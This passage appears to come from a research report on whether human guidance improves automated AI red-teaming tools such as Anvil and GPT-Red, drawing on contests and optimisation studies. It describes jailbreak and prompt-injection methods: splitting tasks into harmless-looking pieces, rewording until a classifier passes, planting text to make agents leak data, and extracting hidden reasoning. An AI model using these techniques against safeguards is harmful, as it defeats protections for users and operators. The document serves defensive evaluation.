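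The gap is much smaller between the program and individual contestants. Three contestants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best broke 75%, about two scenarios more than the program, and the other two did worse than the program. Three people are too few to support any claim about skilled attackers in general, and the 75% is the highest of three scores, selected after the fact. The contestants also spread their effort unevenly across scenarios, while the program had the same limit on each.

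The appendix gives two reasons why such comparisons are difficult. First, contest entrants range from experts to beginners, and some flood the site with submissions, possibly by script, so the average across all entrants understates how strong the good ones are. Second, a person may think for ten minutes before sending one message, while a program can send hundreds in that time, so counting queries favours the person and counting hours favours the program. The participants collectively needed fewer queries than the search attack, and the best used as few as 50, but this is little evidence of which would be cheaper to use.

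### Contests in 2026

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest prompt-injection contest with a detailed report this year. Over three weeks, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models in 41 scenarios. An attack counted only if the agent did the harmful thing and its final reply gave the user no hint of it. Success ranged from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even though so few attempts against Opus succeeded, they broke it in 13 of the 37 scenarios that the main results cover.

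The contest had no automated attacker on the same scenarios, so it can't show whether people or programs did better, or what the two would do together. It does give some evidence of how unevenly attack skill is spread. The researchers looked for attack templates that worked across several models and at least three scenarios with only small changes, and found five. The largest worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models, and every example of it came from one person. The next three also came from one person each. An average over the 464 entrants would miss most of what those four people could add as guides. Lambda's *Prompt injection doesn't care what your agent does for a living* reports that in another contest, many of the 1,433 winning attacks also used a move that carried over from one kind of business to another.

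Dziemian and colleagues also reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on every model. The 44 that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, while none of those taken from the weakly defended Qwen3 VL worked on Opus. This is a reason to seed an automated attacker with attacks that beat a strong target. Many attacks failed when repeated on the model they had originally beaten, so one success in a contest doesn't guarantee a reliable attack.

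The rules of most such contests make it hard to test the effect of guidance. Gray Swan, the AI security company that ran this one, also held a month-long contest with the UK AI Security Institute in spring 2025. Gray Swan (2025) reports that it drew 1.8 million attempts and 62,000 successes. The rules in Gray Swan's *Agent Red Teaming* prohibit automation tools and require contestants to write every submission by hand. This keeps a contest fair, but it excludes both programs working alone and programs guided by people. In October 2026 the company opened a larger contest with $300,000 in prizes. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that a human participant must now drive each AI agent being tested, which appears to rule out unattended runs.

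The people who enter are changing too. Gray Swan's chief executive told Kahn that attacks on agents take more technical skill than attacks on chatbots, and that fewer people are now both able and willing to make them. The top performer on the original platform was a lawyer from Melbourne. A fall in human success from one year's contest to the next could therefore come from stronger models or from different entrants.

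Gray Swan's cybersecurity competition, *Machine in the Middle*, is closer to the subject of this report. It invites entrants to report how people working with AI compare with "solo approaches" in speed, success rates and new techniques, and uses a survey beforehand to help measure gains in skill. If "solo" means a person without AI, the comparison will again measure what AI adds to people. If entrants choose their own way of working, the results would also have the same self-selection problem as Crucible.

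### The limits these results place on uplift

Contest results can cap the uplift even though they don't measure it. A guided team can't break more than every target, so guidance can never add more than the program's own failure rate:

U(b) ≤ 1 − A(b)

The search attack failed 31% of the time on the 29 shared scenarios, so human guidance could have raised its success rate by at most 31 percentage points. Contestants broke all 29 scenarios, so this limit can't be lowered by excluding impossible ones. But that took many contestants, and the contest doesn't show how much of the 31 points one person guiding the search could have gained. Guidance could also have lowered the success rate.

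The cap on uplift depends heavily on the target. With Spotlighting in place, the search attack succeeded 99% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 47% against GPT-5 Mini, so human guidance could add at most one percentage point against the first and 53 against the second. Researchers studying guidance should choose targets that the program often fails to break.

The same paper contains one comparison that comes close to measuring the effect of guidance. Against a defence called MELON, the search attack succeeded 76% of the time without any information about how the defence worked. When the researchers gave it full details of MELON's design, success rose to 95%. A person could supply such information before a run, and here it raised the success rate by 19 percentage points. The figure covers one defence and one program whose results vary between runs, and the help was published documentation,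 which takes almost no effort to supply. An expert's hunch about an undocumented defence might help more or less.

Contests also produce material for better tests. NIST, the US standards agency, values them as a way to see how AI systems hold up under adversarial pressure, and testers already reuse the winning attacks. Gray Swan draws the attacks for its own tests from 19 public contests, according to its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. An evaluator could give such attacks to one copy of an automated attacker, withhold them from another, and run both on new scenarios at the same budget. Much of the setup already exists, because the environment from the 2026 contest is public. The attacks would have to be unpublished, because a model may have learned published ones in training, and then even the copy given no human attacks would have them. The organisers of that contest published only 95 of its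 8,648 successful attacks and gave the full set to government institutes in Britain and the United States, so those institutes are well placed to run the comparison.

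## Evidence from developers' automated attackers

Unlike contest organisers, developers can switch a safeguard off to see what it contributes, bring back an older version of it, and let a program attack for days without anyone suspending its account. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each built an automated attacker with this kind of access, and both attackers did better than the people they were compared with. OpenAI described its attacker, GPT-Red, in July, and Anthropic announced Anvil in November. Each developer attacked its own models and set its own rules for counting a success. The results are evidence that automation beats people at these tasks, but they don't show how much human guidance would add, because none of the reported comparisons gives the program a human guide.

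### How Anvil works

Anthropic built Anvil to save time. According to 智东西, the company reasoned that attackers can spend weeks or months probing a model after its release, while the developer has only hours or days to test the safeguards beforehand. Anthropic used to rely on contractors and bug bounties, which pay outsiders for the flaws they find. As the safeguards improved, people found serious flaws less often in the time available.

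Anvil extends an earlier Anthropic tool called Investigator Agent. It starts many independent sessions in parallel, each with its own copy of Claude attacking the target model and its classifier. Within a session, Claude runs the usual attack loop over as many turns as the approach needs. Anvil leaves more of the planning to the attacking model than traditional testing tools do.

Researchers can also give the sessions seed strategies. 智东西 mentions spreading a request over several turns and writing it in a foreign language. Any capable model already knows both, so seeds like these may add little, though an expert's unpublished trick might add more.

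Anvil's strength depends heavily on its tools. Anthropic's best earlier system could rewind a conversation and try a different message, but it had no tools for probing the classifier's score or exploring complicated strategies. Anvil completed 118 of 124 cybersecurity tasks, while the earlier system completed 75 with a similar attack budget. People made this 35-percentage-point difference possible by designing a better attacker.

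Anvil also generally gets past a target's safeguards more often when it runs on a stronger Claude. When Anthropic ran Anvil with the attacking model's own safeguards switched on, those safeguards blocked up to 97% of the sessions, 85% of them at the first request. Anvil's results therefore describe an attacker who has a frontier model with its safeguards off. An outsider who built the same tool on the public version of Claude would have nearly every session blocked, and would have to jailbreak the attacking model first or settle for a less guarded one.

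### The biology comparison

In Anthropic's bounties, people try to get detailed answers to eight forbidden biological questions. In one round, testers spent 430 hours over more than seven weeks and found a highly severe jailbreak for one question and weaker ones for three others.

Anthropic tested Anvil on the same eight questions against three generations of classifiers that had protected Anthropic's public models. In 24 to 48 hours, Anvil beat the most severe jailbreak people had found in 23 of the 24 pairings of question and classifier, and matched it in the other.

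Those 48 hours aren't comparable with the 430. Anthropic (2026) drew the human side of the pairings from all the bounties it ran on these classifiers between 20 April and 11 September, rather than from that one round. The 48 hours are also clock time, during which many sessions run at once. Forty sessions, for example, would do 1,920 hours of work in that time.

In a better check, which compared the two at the same number of requests, Anvil's jailbreaks were also more severe on average than people's, so Anvil didn't do better merely by sending more requests. This is strong evidence, because comparing at equal numbers of requests usually favours people. It doesn't show whether Anvil or people would do better for the same money.

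The 24 pairings also provide less evidence than 24 independent tests would, because a jailbreak that works on one question often works on another with small changes, and successive classifiers probably share some weaknesses. Still, Anvil lost none of the pairings.

Part of Anvil's lead over the bounty hunters may come from better information. Anvil has a tool for probing the classifier's score, which can show that one blocked message came closer to passing than another. If the bounty hunters could see only whether a message got through, they lacked the graded feedback that makes a search efficient. A fair trial of guidance would have to give the guided team and the unguided program the same information about the target.

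### Why people found more kinds of attack

Anthropic also scored how well each of the 54 types of strategy from the biology transcripts worked.

| Who used the strategy | Types | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| People and Anvil | 30 | Anvil had the higher average on 21 |
| People only | 18 | Median of 0.38 |
| Anvil only | 6 | Median of 0.65 |

People's wider range of strategies is compatible with Anvil's higher scores. A strategy counts toward a side's range if it appears in the sample at all, however badly it works, while the score depends on how well the attacker carries it out.

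How the two sides work probably explains the rest. A bounty draws people with different backgrounds and hunches, many of whom will try an idea a few times and move on. Anvil's sessions all run on the same kind of model, so they tend to start from similar ideas, but each can keep refining one idea long after a person would have lost patience. If the bookshop owner had 30 customers test the assistant for an hour each, they would come up with more ways of asking for the ending than 30 copies of one good attacker would, though the copies might still get more endings.

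It is less clear what to make of the low scores of the 18 strategies that only people used. They may simply be poor ideas, which Anvil was right to ignore. Or they may be good ideas that people carried out badly. The 30 shared strategies lend some support to the second reading, since Anvil usually got more out of the same idea than people did. If that holds for the other 18 as well, people could improve Anvil's results by suggesting strategies and leaving the execution to the program. Anthropic could find out by giving the 18 strategies to half of Anvil's sessions and withholding them from the rest. (The size of the overlap also gives a rough way to estimate how many strategies neither side found.)

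The scores call for some caution, since the median of 0.65 rests on only six types.

### The goal that Anvil met

Anthropic had set a target for such a system before the name Anvil was public. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) preserves the target's wording as of 19 February. By 1 January 2027, the company aimed to have an internal method for finding jailbreaks in its chemical and biological classifiers that "matches or exceeds the current collective abilities" of everyone in its bug bounty. It would judge this with a report on whether its internal findings were more substantial in aggregate than the bounty's. It had "moderate confidence" that it would succeed. It declared the goal met on 6 October, based on the 24 pairings, and removed it from the roadmap on 19 October.

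Anthropic expected "significant automation", but a method in which a group of employees steered a program would also have met the goal. Meeting the goal therefore does not show whether such a group would do better than Anvil alone.

"More substantial in aggregate" also depends heavily on judgment, because Anvil was clearly ahead on severity but people were ahead on the number of different strategies. Anthropic made that judgment itself, and the comparison covers only biological classifiers, though the goal also named chemical weapons. Radar Digital's *Anthropic outperforms humans in 23 of 24 safety tests* (2026) rightly cautions that results on one set of questions and safeguards don't establish general superiority over safety experts.

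Anthropic's stated reason for the goal was to stay ahead of state-sponsored attackers with large teams. Such a team would have its own automated attacker and skilled people to guide it, so a developer that wants to stay ahead of it needs to know how much those people would add. An automated attacker that beats bounty hunters doesn't show how much human guidance would add to it.

### The cybersecurity comparison

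The biology tests require an attacker to get information from the target, while the cybersecurity tests require it to get the target to complete an entire hacking task in a simulated environment without setting off the classifier. Anthropic used four sets of cybersecurity tasks. ExploitBench V8 has 41 tasks built on old flaws in part of the Chrome browser, ExploitGym uses old flaws in open-source software, and the other two sets are Anthropic's own. Anvil got a protected Claude Opus 5 to complete the great majority of the tasks. On ExploitBench, the hardest set, Anvil needed about 2,800 messages per task on average.

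Anthropic then ran Anvil against the same model with the safeguards off. Most tasks took 100 to 1,000 messages without the safeguards and 1,000 to 10,000 with them, and the largest increase from the safeguards was 28-fold. This is a budget multiple much like *k*, except that it measures the effect of a safeguard instead of a guide. The same method would work for guidance, by comparing how many messages Anvil needs per task with and without a person's help.

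For a human comparison, Anthropic invited outside experts to attack four model endpoints (points of access to a model) on six tasks, which again makes 24 pairings. The experts attempted 22 and reported breaking 11. Anthropic found from the transcripts that in nine of the 11, a helper model with weaker safeguards, or none, had written or run some of the attack code. Anthropic counts a break only if the protected target performs every step, so it excluded those nine, which lowered the experts' success rate from 50% of attempted pairings to 9%. Anvil broke all 24 under the strict rule, taking between half an hour and three and a half hours to find its first break. It also broke the ExploitBench and Firefox tasks on which the experts had failed.

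The strict rule makes sense for measuring how well one model's safeguards work, although real attackers may also have helper models, which matters when choosing a threat model. But the count of two breaks out of 22 probably understates what the experts could have done. A team that believes it has broken a pairing has no reason to keep looking for a way to break it without the helper. If the experts didn't know that Anthropic would discount breaks that relied on the helper, they may have stopped early nine times.

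Human experts have also struggled to find a universal jailbreak in this field. In one exercise, two outside teams spent more than 225 hours and 42,000 requests on Claude Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 without finding one.

Anvil mainly broke tasks into pieces that look harmless on their own and reworded or translated requests until some version got past the classifier. More than 84% of its sessions included at least five consecutive attempts to find the classifier's boundary. Rewording the same request repeatedly is tedious, and a human guide would probably add little to it. Deciding how to divide a task takes more insight, so a guide might contribute more there, though no one has measured this.

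### The hidden-reasoning comparison

Claude models reason in writing before they answer, and Anthropic doesn't show users the full text of that reasoning. In the third set of tests, attackers tried to make a model reveal this text while it worked on mathematics, science and programming problems. Anthropic scored each leak for completeness and classed those above a set threshold as substantial.

Human experts sent about 2.04 million requests in all, and Anvil sent about 132,000 over roughly 649 sessions. Anvil took 435 requests to reach a first substantial leak, compared with about 102,200 for the experts, and it succeeded on more problems. Its worst leaks were no more severe than the experts'.

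That 235-fold difference is less reliable than it looks, because it compares one event on each side and the time of a first success depends a good deal on luck. The experts also took a little over 27 hours to reach their first leak, which works out at about one request per second. That is too fast for manual typing, since even ten people working at the same time would each have had to send six requests a minute without a break. The experts almost certainly used scripts, so the comparison was between Anvil and people with simpler automation of their own. Scripts can waste many requests quickly, so the count doesn't show how many requests human judgment needs.

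Anthropic also used Anvil to compare successive versions of the classifier. To speed this up, it built a library of 79 sessions, each pairing a problem with a strategy that had already worked. Evaluations using the library took three hours instead of about a day and ranked the versions in the same order. This is the closest to a test of seeding in the reported work on Anvil, and it suggests that starting from a proven strategy can save much of the search. But it doesn't measure guidance uplift, because some of the saving may come from running a fixed set of sessions, and a strategy from Anvil's own earlier runs can seed a session but isn't human guidance.

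The classifier work was a rare chance to check whether an automated attacker predicts what real attackers can do, because Anthropic could also see how often people extracted reasoning in ordinary traffic.

| Measure | Earlier safeguards | Later safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded attacks that the classifier missed | 31.5% | 0.4% |
| Requests until half of Anvil's sessions succeeded (Fable 5.1) | 1,254 | 3,764 |
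| Successful extraction in real traffic (Opus 5) | 18.6% | 8.1% |
| Successful extraction in real traffic (Fable 5.1) | 33.8% | 0% |

All four measures improved. Anthropic made other changes in the same period and doesn't attribute the whole drop in real attacks to Anvil. Even so, safeguards that made attacks harder for Anvil also seem to have made real attackers less successful. The classifier stopped nearly all of the recorded attacks, but real attackers still succeeded 8.1% of the time against Opus 5, so the recorded attacks overstate how well the safeguards work. Real attackers can adapt, and some presumably guide programs of their own.

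### How GPT-Red learns to attack

Anvil gives a general-purpose model a good set of tools. OpenAI went further and trained a model, GPT-Red, specifically to attack. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, report that the training started from GPT-5.5 and used about as much computing as OpenAI spends on the reinforcement learning stage of its main models. Most of the training was on prompt injection, with less on long conversations and jailbreaks, which are the focus of the Anvil tests.

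The method is *self-play*: an attacker and several defenders learn at the same time, each from the other's progress. One round goes like this:

1. The training program picks a task, such as finding a file for a user, and a defender to carry it out.
2. It picks a place where an outsider could plausibly plant text, such as one web page or one email, and a goal for the attacker, such as getting the defender to leak a password.
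3. GPT-Red tries out drafts on the defender and submits one.
4. Automatic checks look for rule-breaking. An attack that changes something no outsider could reach earns nothing.
5. The defender carries on with the planted text in front of it. GPT-Red earns a reward if the defender does what the attacker wanted, and the defender earns one for resisting and finishing the user's task.
6. The training algorithm adjusts both models.

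In a smaller trial of the method, the attacker's success rate dipped each time the defender learned to block a type of attack and recovered when the attacker found a new one. Attackers often settled on a narrow set of tricks against a single defender, but a mixed group pushed them to look for each model's particular weakness. In an experiment with nine defenders, attacks that worked on one often failed on the others.

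Mistakes in the goals, rules and rewards that people write carry over into what the attacker learns. In one exercise, the defender had instructions never to use certain symbols. An attacking model asked it to reply in Chinese, and the automatic check counted this as a violation, though a human judge would not have. Wallace and colleagues say their attackers commonly exploit ambiguities like this.

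### What querying the defender adds

GPT-Red tests its draft attacks on the defender through a tool. It submits an attack as a file, and the tool plants the text, runs the defender and reports what the defender did. The tool also returns comments from judge models and the probabilities the defender gave to its own words. Those probabilities, which an outside attacker would seldom see, can show that a failed attack nearly worked. GPT-Red can also write code to produce variants, and in one case it narrowed down a secret PIN by repeatedly dividing up the remaining possibilities.

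Wallace and colleagues tested how much it helps an attacking model to learn from the replies. They gave a fixed model, not GPT-Red itself, the same number of queries in two conditions. In one, each attempt was independent, and in the other, the model saw the results of its earlier attempts. The attack success rate, meaning the share of test cases in which at least one attempt succeeded, rose with the number of queries in both conditions. It was higher when the model could learn from earlier attempts, and the difference grew with more queries.

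Simple arithmetic shows why the difference grows. An attacker with a 1% chance per independent attempt succeeds at least once in *n* attempts with probability

1 − 0.99ⁿ

If an attacker has a 1% chance of success on each attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once is 10% after ten attempts and 63% after 100. If it learns enough from each failure to add a tenth of a percentage point to its next chance, those figures rise to 14% and over 99%. Learning therefore adds 4 points after ten attempts and 36 after 100.

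A person guiding an attack also reads failed attempts and changes the plan. The better a program does this by itself, the less a human guide may have left to do, at least on targets where the program can learn from its failures.

GPT-Red, which was developed from GPT-5.5, succeeded more often than GPT-5.5 on prompt-injection scenarios at the same number of queries, and it also chose to send more queries. OpenAI then had both models attack a coding agent. Each model had ten data-theft tasks, which it could work through in any order, and it could carry lessons from one task to the next. Over three runs each, they did about equally well on the easy tasks, but GPT-5.5 stalled on the harder ones while GPT-Red kept finding attacks. A person would normally step in when a run stalls, but OpenAI did not test whether human guidance could have got GPT-5.5 as far as GPT-Red got alone.

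### GPT-Red against human attackers

To compare its models with human attackers, OpenAI reused scenarios from the 2025 prompt-injection contest that Dziemian and colleagues analysed. It replaced the contestants' attacks with ones written by its models and tested these on GPT-5.1. GPT-5.5 roughly matched the human average when it had to write a single attack without trying it out, and did considerably better when it could query the defender first. GPT-Red did best, scoring far above the human average.

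That average is a modest standard because it hides the results of the few contestants who wrote the most widely applicable attacks. It may also include failed drafts, which would make the comparison unfair to people. Contestants made nearly 600 attempts each, most of them failures, while GPT-Red practises first and submits only the attack it selects. Letting each person nominate one final attack would be fairer.

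People had also chosen the scenarios and the goals before GPT-Red began. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the result doesn't make GPT-Red better than people in every respect, since people may think of scenarios or whole classes of attack that it never tries.

The same division of labour appears in OpenAI's most realistic test. Andon Labs runs an AI agent called Vendy, which manages a vending machine in OpenAI's office and deals with customers over Slack. The researchers gave GPT-Red a description of the system, a simulation to practise on and three objectives: cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, have Vendy order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order. GPT-Red achieved all three objectives. The description, simulation and objectives are human guidance given before a run, and nobody measured how GPT-Red would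 have done with less of it.

OpenAI then trained GPT-5.6 on attacks from GPT-Red. When it reran the recorded human attacks from the contest on the new model, none succeeded. New attacks by GPT-Red in the same kind of scenarios succeeded in just under 4% of attempts, though the model was tested without the extra protections it has in OpenAI's products. A tester with only the recorded human attacks would have found no weakness in GPT-5.6. The 4% could also be too low, because GPT-5.6 learned to resist the kinds of attack that GPT-Red tends to produce. A person who steered GPT-Red away from those kinds might get through more often.

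### How much room is left for a guide

Both systems can take direction. Anvil accepts seed strategies, and Wallace and colleagues found GPT-Red "highly controllable" when they gave it examples or general advice on strategy. They judged this by reading its attacks. Controllable here means that GPT-Red follows a guide's suggestions, including bad ones. They report no figures on whether guidance raises or lowers its success rate.

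Chen and colleagues ran the missing condition in their work on repairing models, and human starting ideas gave their agents no advantage. That result may not carry over to attacks, for two reasons. First, their agents could check every idea against public benchmarks after about half an hour of training, so a poor starting idea set them back only briefly. An attacker that can't see a classifier's score has a much harder time telling which ideas are worth pursuing. Second, people in that study contributed ideas only at the start and didn't step in when an agent was stuck.

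The success rates do set an upper limit on what a guide could add. Anvil completed all but six of the 124 cybersecurity tasks, so guidance could raise its success rate by less than 5 percentage points. The earlier system failed on 49, so its limit was nearly 40 points. Better tools removed most of the room for improvement on those tasks, and a guide could now help mainly by saving time and messages. GPT-5.6 is a far better target for a study of guidance because GPT-Red fails against it more than 96% of the time, which leaves a lot of room for a guide to raise the success rate.

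## Evidence from people and automated search working together

Researchers in fields other than red teaming have compared a search program running alone with the same program guided by a person, sometimes at the same budget. The oldest of these experiments come from optimisation, where a program looks for the best arrangement of something, such as a delivery route or a factory schedule. The program makes a small change to its current solution, scores the result and keeps what looks useful, much as an automated attacker does with its messages.

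### Guiding a search for ten minutes

*Human-guided search* (Klau, Lesh and colleagues, 2009) surveys a project that began at Mitsubishi Electric's research laboratories. Its software displays the current solution, and the user can change it by hand, return to an earlier one, start or stop the search, and mark parts of the solution as frozen or free to move. Marking can greatly narrow the search. For example, seven items in a row have 5,040 possible orders, but if the program may only swap neighbours, freezing one item and partly restricting two others leaves 12 orders to search.

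The main experiment used two kinds of puzzle. In Delivery, the aim was to deliver as many packages as possible without driving further than a set distance. In Crossing, the aim was to rearrange the points of a diagram so that as few lines as possible crossed. Four students trained for two to four hours and then guided the search for ten minutes per puzzle. The researchers also ran the program alone on the same puzzles for up to 150 minutes. The program used *tabu search*, which temporarily forbids reversing recent changes so that the search doesn't keep returning to the same solutions.

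| Time given to the program alone | Delivery: guided result better / worse | Crossing: guided result better / worse / tied |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 16 / 4 | 14 / 3 / 3 |
| 20 minutes | 10 / 10 | 11 / 6 / 3 |
| 60 minutes | 8 / 12 | 10 / 8 / 2 |
| 150 minutes | 4 / 16 | 9 / 9 / 2 |

When both had ten minutes, the guided team usually beat the program alone. To match ten guided minutes, the program alone needed an average of 61 minutes on Delivery and 79 on Crossing, which gives budget multiples *k* of about 6 and 8, respectively. Both multiples are probably too low, because the program had not matched the guided team's result on some puzzles when the runs stopped at 150 minutes.

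The results behind the average also varied a lot. On Delivery, the program had overtaken the guided result on half the puzzles within 20 minutes, so *k* was 2 or less for a typical puzzle. A minority of puzzles, on which guidance helped a great deal, raised the average to 6. On Crossing, the average losing margin for guided results was larger than the average winning margin. Some students were consistently better than others. The comparison counts only minutes at the screen, which leaves out the training, and it treats a minute of a student's time as equal to a minute of computing.

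The students also guided a weaker program, which accepted any improvement it found and searched again from there. *k* was more than 15 on Delivery and 13.5 on Crossing, so guidance multiplied the weaker program's budget by more than it multiplied tabu search's. But tabu search alone matched the guided weaker program in under half an hour. In this case, a better algorithm provided part of the improvement that otherwise came from guidance, just as better tools left a guide less room to improve Anvil's success rate. Klau and colleagues leave open whether guidance matters more or less as programs get faster.

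*Human-Guided Simple Search* (Anderson, Anderson and colleagues, 2000) reports an earlier test from the same project, which used a standard set of vehicle-routing problems. After 90 minutes of preparation by the program and 90 minutes of human guidance, the solutions needed 11.88 vehicles on average, compared with 12.06 after the program ran alone for 20 hours. The best known solutions needed 11.5. The guided runs therefore closed about a third of the gap between the program's result and the best known one, in less than a sixth of the time.

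### Structure that the score misses

The project's packing problem helps explain why guidance worked. The task was to fit rectangles into a strip of fixed width using as little height as possible. The program placed the rectangles one at a time, each as low and then as far left as it would fit, and tried many different orders. It scored only the finished packing, whereas a person could see that the left half was already tightly packed, freeze it, and have the program work on the right half.

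People could also make repairs in several steps, which often led to packings that the program's placement rule could not produce from any order of rectangles. No *k* exists in those cases, because the program would never find the packing by itself. Klau and colleagues ran the program for two hours on each of 15 problems, then asked users to find a packing one percentage point closer to the optimum. The users took about 15 minutes on average and never more than 30. They knew what score they had to beat, which may have told them when to keep trying.

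Bug finding is a closer parallel to attacking an AI system. An automated bug finder that runs the software it is testing can only find faults in code it reaches. In *Rise of the HaCRS*, Shoshitaishvili, Weissbacher and colleagues propose adding human help to such a system. Their slides describe two kinds of check that can block it. One kind compares the input with a particular number, name or sum, and a tool can often work out what will pass. The other kind tests, for example, whether the user has won a game, and passing it requires understanding what the software is for, which people can contribute while automation provides scale.

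This group's earlier system found, exploited and repaired software flaws with no human help, and came third in the Cyber Grand Challenge, a contest that the US defence research agency DARPA created for such systems. Its performance showed them the limits of full automation and persuaded them to bring people back for some of the work. Winning a simple game requires no knowledge of software security, so the helper need not always be an expert. Today's language models can read instructions and play many games themselves, so a human helper would have less of this kind of help to give than in 2017.

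An attack on a model can stall in a similar way when every refusal gets the same low score. A person who reads the refusals may see a pattern that suggests what to try next, but this adds nothing if the program's own critic model has already detected the pattern.

In one application from the same project, people also failed to help. The program folded a simplified protein on a grid, and users found it hard to guide, perhaps because the geometry is unintuitive. The program did very well alone. For one sequence of 85 units, it found an arrangement with an energy of −53, which is better (lower) than the −52 that earlier researchers had conjectured was the best possible.

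Even so, human use of the software had contributed to that result. The developers designed a new move to make it less tedious for users to move several units by hand, and it turned out to be excellent for the automatic search. They also improved an automatic packing method after watching it miss opportunities. Someone who spends a week guiding an attacker may contribute more by improving the tool afterwards than by anything they type during the week, and a trial that measures only the guided runs would miss this.

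### How a guide can waste the budget

A guide who narrows the search saves time if the remaining options include the answer, but otherwise makes it impossible to find. Suppose the bookshop program has 100 ideas for getting an ending out of one assistant. Only one works, each takes an hour to test, and the program tries them in random order. A guide spends four hours reading old transcripts and then picks 20 ideas. The guide's list contains the working idea 60% of the time, three times as often as a random list of 20 would.

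| Budget | Program alone | Program may use only the guide's list | Program tries the guide's list first, then the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 hours | 20% | 48% | 48% |
| 80 hours | 80% | 60% | 88% |

With 20 hours, the guide more than doubles the chance of success despite using a fifth of the budget. With 80 hours, the same guide and list lower the chance of success by 20 points if the program has to stick to the list, but raise it by 8 points if the program may move on. Having to stick to the list hurts the longer run because the program would eventually have reached the ideas that the guide ruled out.

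How good the guide has to be therefore depends on the budget. In the 20-hour run, guided search does as well as unguided search if the list contains the working idea 25% of the time. In the 80-hour run, the list has to contain it 80% of the time if the program must stick to the list, but only a third of the time if the program can go on to test its other ideas. Advice about what to try first is much safer than advice about what to rule out, at least when the program has time to test most of its ideas anyway.

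In real searches, one failed attempt can improve the next, so a person who interrupts a run may throw away progress that hasn't shown up in the score yet. But a program can keep refining a hopeless idea for longer than any person would. Scott and colleagues, who studied users of the Mitsubishi software, found that people could pick out promising areas and manage how much computing each part of a problem received. The second skill would be useful for deciding when an attack run has stalled.

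### Which tasks gain from adding a person

The optimisation studies used only a few people and puzzles. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two alone by 0.23. They found the same pattern in their 2026 update on generative AI, which drew on almost entirely different studies.

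One of the breakdowns compares the combination with the AI alone, which neither average does. When the AI was stronger than the people, the "better of the two" was the AI, and the combination did worse than it by 0.54 standard deviations. That difference is a kind of guidance uplift, and it is negative. When the people were stronger, the combination beat them by 0.46 standard deviations, and so beat the AI by even more.

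Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the pattern with an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues, in which participants from the same pool used the same screen to classify different kinds of material with AI advice.

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together | Gain over the AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% | −4 points |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% | +17 points |

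The AI was equally accurate on both tasks, so its accuracy can't explain why people helped on one and hurt on the other. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are worse than the AI at a task are also worse at judging when to overrule it.

Anvil and GPT-Red beat the people that their developers compared them with. If the same pattern holds for attacks, a typical tester who guides either system will make it weaker. That is a serious possibility, but in more than 95% of the human-AI systems in the meta-analysis, the person made the final decision after hearing from the AI, so they could replace a correct answer with a wrong one. In guided red teaming, the target's response determines whether an attack succeeds. A guide can waste queries on bad ideas, but if the program has already got the bookshop assistant to reveal an ending, the guide's doubts don't make the attack fail.

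The type of task also matters. About 85% of the results came from decision tasks, where people choose from a fixed set of options. In these tasks, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.27 standard deviations. In creation tasks, where people produce something open-ended such as a text or an image, it did better by 0.19. Writing an attack is closer to creation, but the gain in creation tasks is based on only 34 results and could easily be zero (95% interval −0.09 to 0.48). The difference between the two types of task is better established than that gain.

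Dividing the work between people and AI looks more promising than having both do all of it. In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues found only three experiments in which people and AI did separate, predetermined parts of a task. These showed a gain of 0.22, again too uncertain to distinguish from zero. More evidence was available by October 2026. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro and colleagues report that combinations with some division of labour did better against both baselines. They treat this as an idea to test in future experiments, because the studies that divided the work may also have differed in other ways and they did not correct for the number of factors they checked. For red teaming, the finding suggests letting the person choose goals or spot false successes while the program does the rewording, instead of having the person approve every message.

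### Tools that made human attackers faster

In two studies from 2022, people used tools to help them attack language models. Ziegler and colleagues, in *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*, had contractors look for passages that a classifier trained to catch descriptions of injury would miss. A tool showed the contractors which words mattered most to the classifier and suggested replacements. It cut the average time to find a passage from 20 minutes to 13, and from 44 minutes to 26 after the researchers had trained the classifier on earlier attacks. Bartolo and colleagues, in *Models in the Loop*, gave people a model that suggested questions meant to fool a question-answering system. The suggestions sped up the work by more than 30%, and questions fooled the system more than five times as often.

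Both results measure what a tool adds to a person, which is the reverse of guidance uplift. A fivefold gain from adding a tool in 2022 is therefore no basis for estimating the gain from adding a person to an automated attacker in 2026. If the tool accounts for most of the team's performance, the gain from adding it can be very large even when adding the person gains almost nothing.

### Human ideas as starting directions

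Chen and colleagues ran the most thorough recent test of human starting ideas, with agents that repaired models instead of attacking them.

Each team had five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8. The agents read a shared literature survey, proposed training methods, and tried each one on a small model. A separate evaluator then scored each method by how much it closed the gap between the untrained model's behaviour and perfect behaviour. The agents shared their results and could build on one another's code. Each run lasted up to 48 hours.

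The human ideas came from 28 researchers, each of whom had written a paper on at least one of the failures in the study. All had done technical AI safety work for at least a year, and they averaged 2.5 years. They had up to eight hours per idea and submitted 30 ideas, covering seven of the study's ten failures, such as deception, sycophancy and vulnerability to jailbreaks. A second expert checked each idea.

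Chen and colleagues first tested the researchers' ideas as written. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average search of 6.4 hours. Anthropic reports that on deception, the agents closed an average of 85% of the gap across several runs, while six researchers' methods averaged 20%. The comparison favored the agents, because the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, and each agent result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues decline to treat it as a direct comparison.

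The researchers then tested guidance by comparing 30 new runs that each started from one human idea with 30 runs in which the agents picked their own direction. Guided agents had to implement the idea faithfully first and then improve on it. They could add other techniques, and could drop the idea if they had given it a fair try and something else clearly worked better. The two groups performed about equally well.

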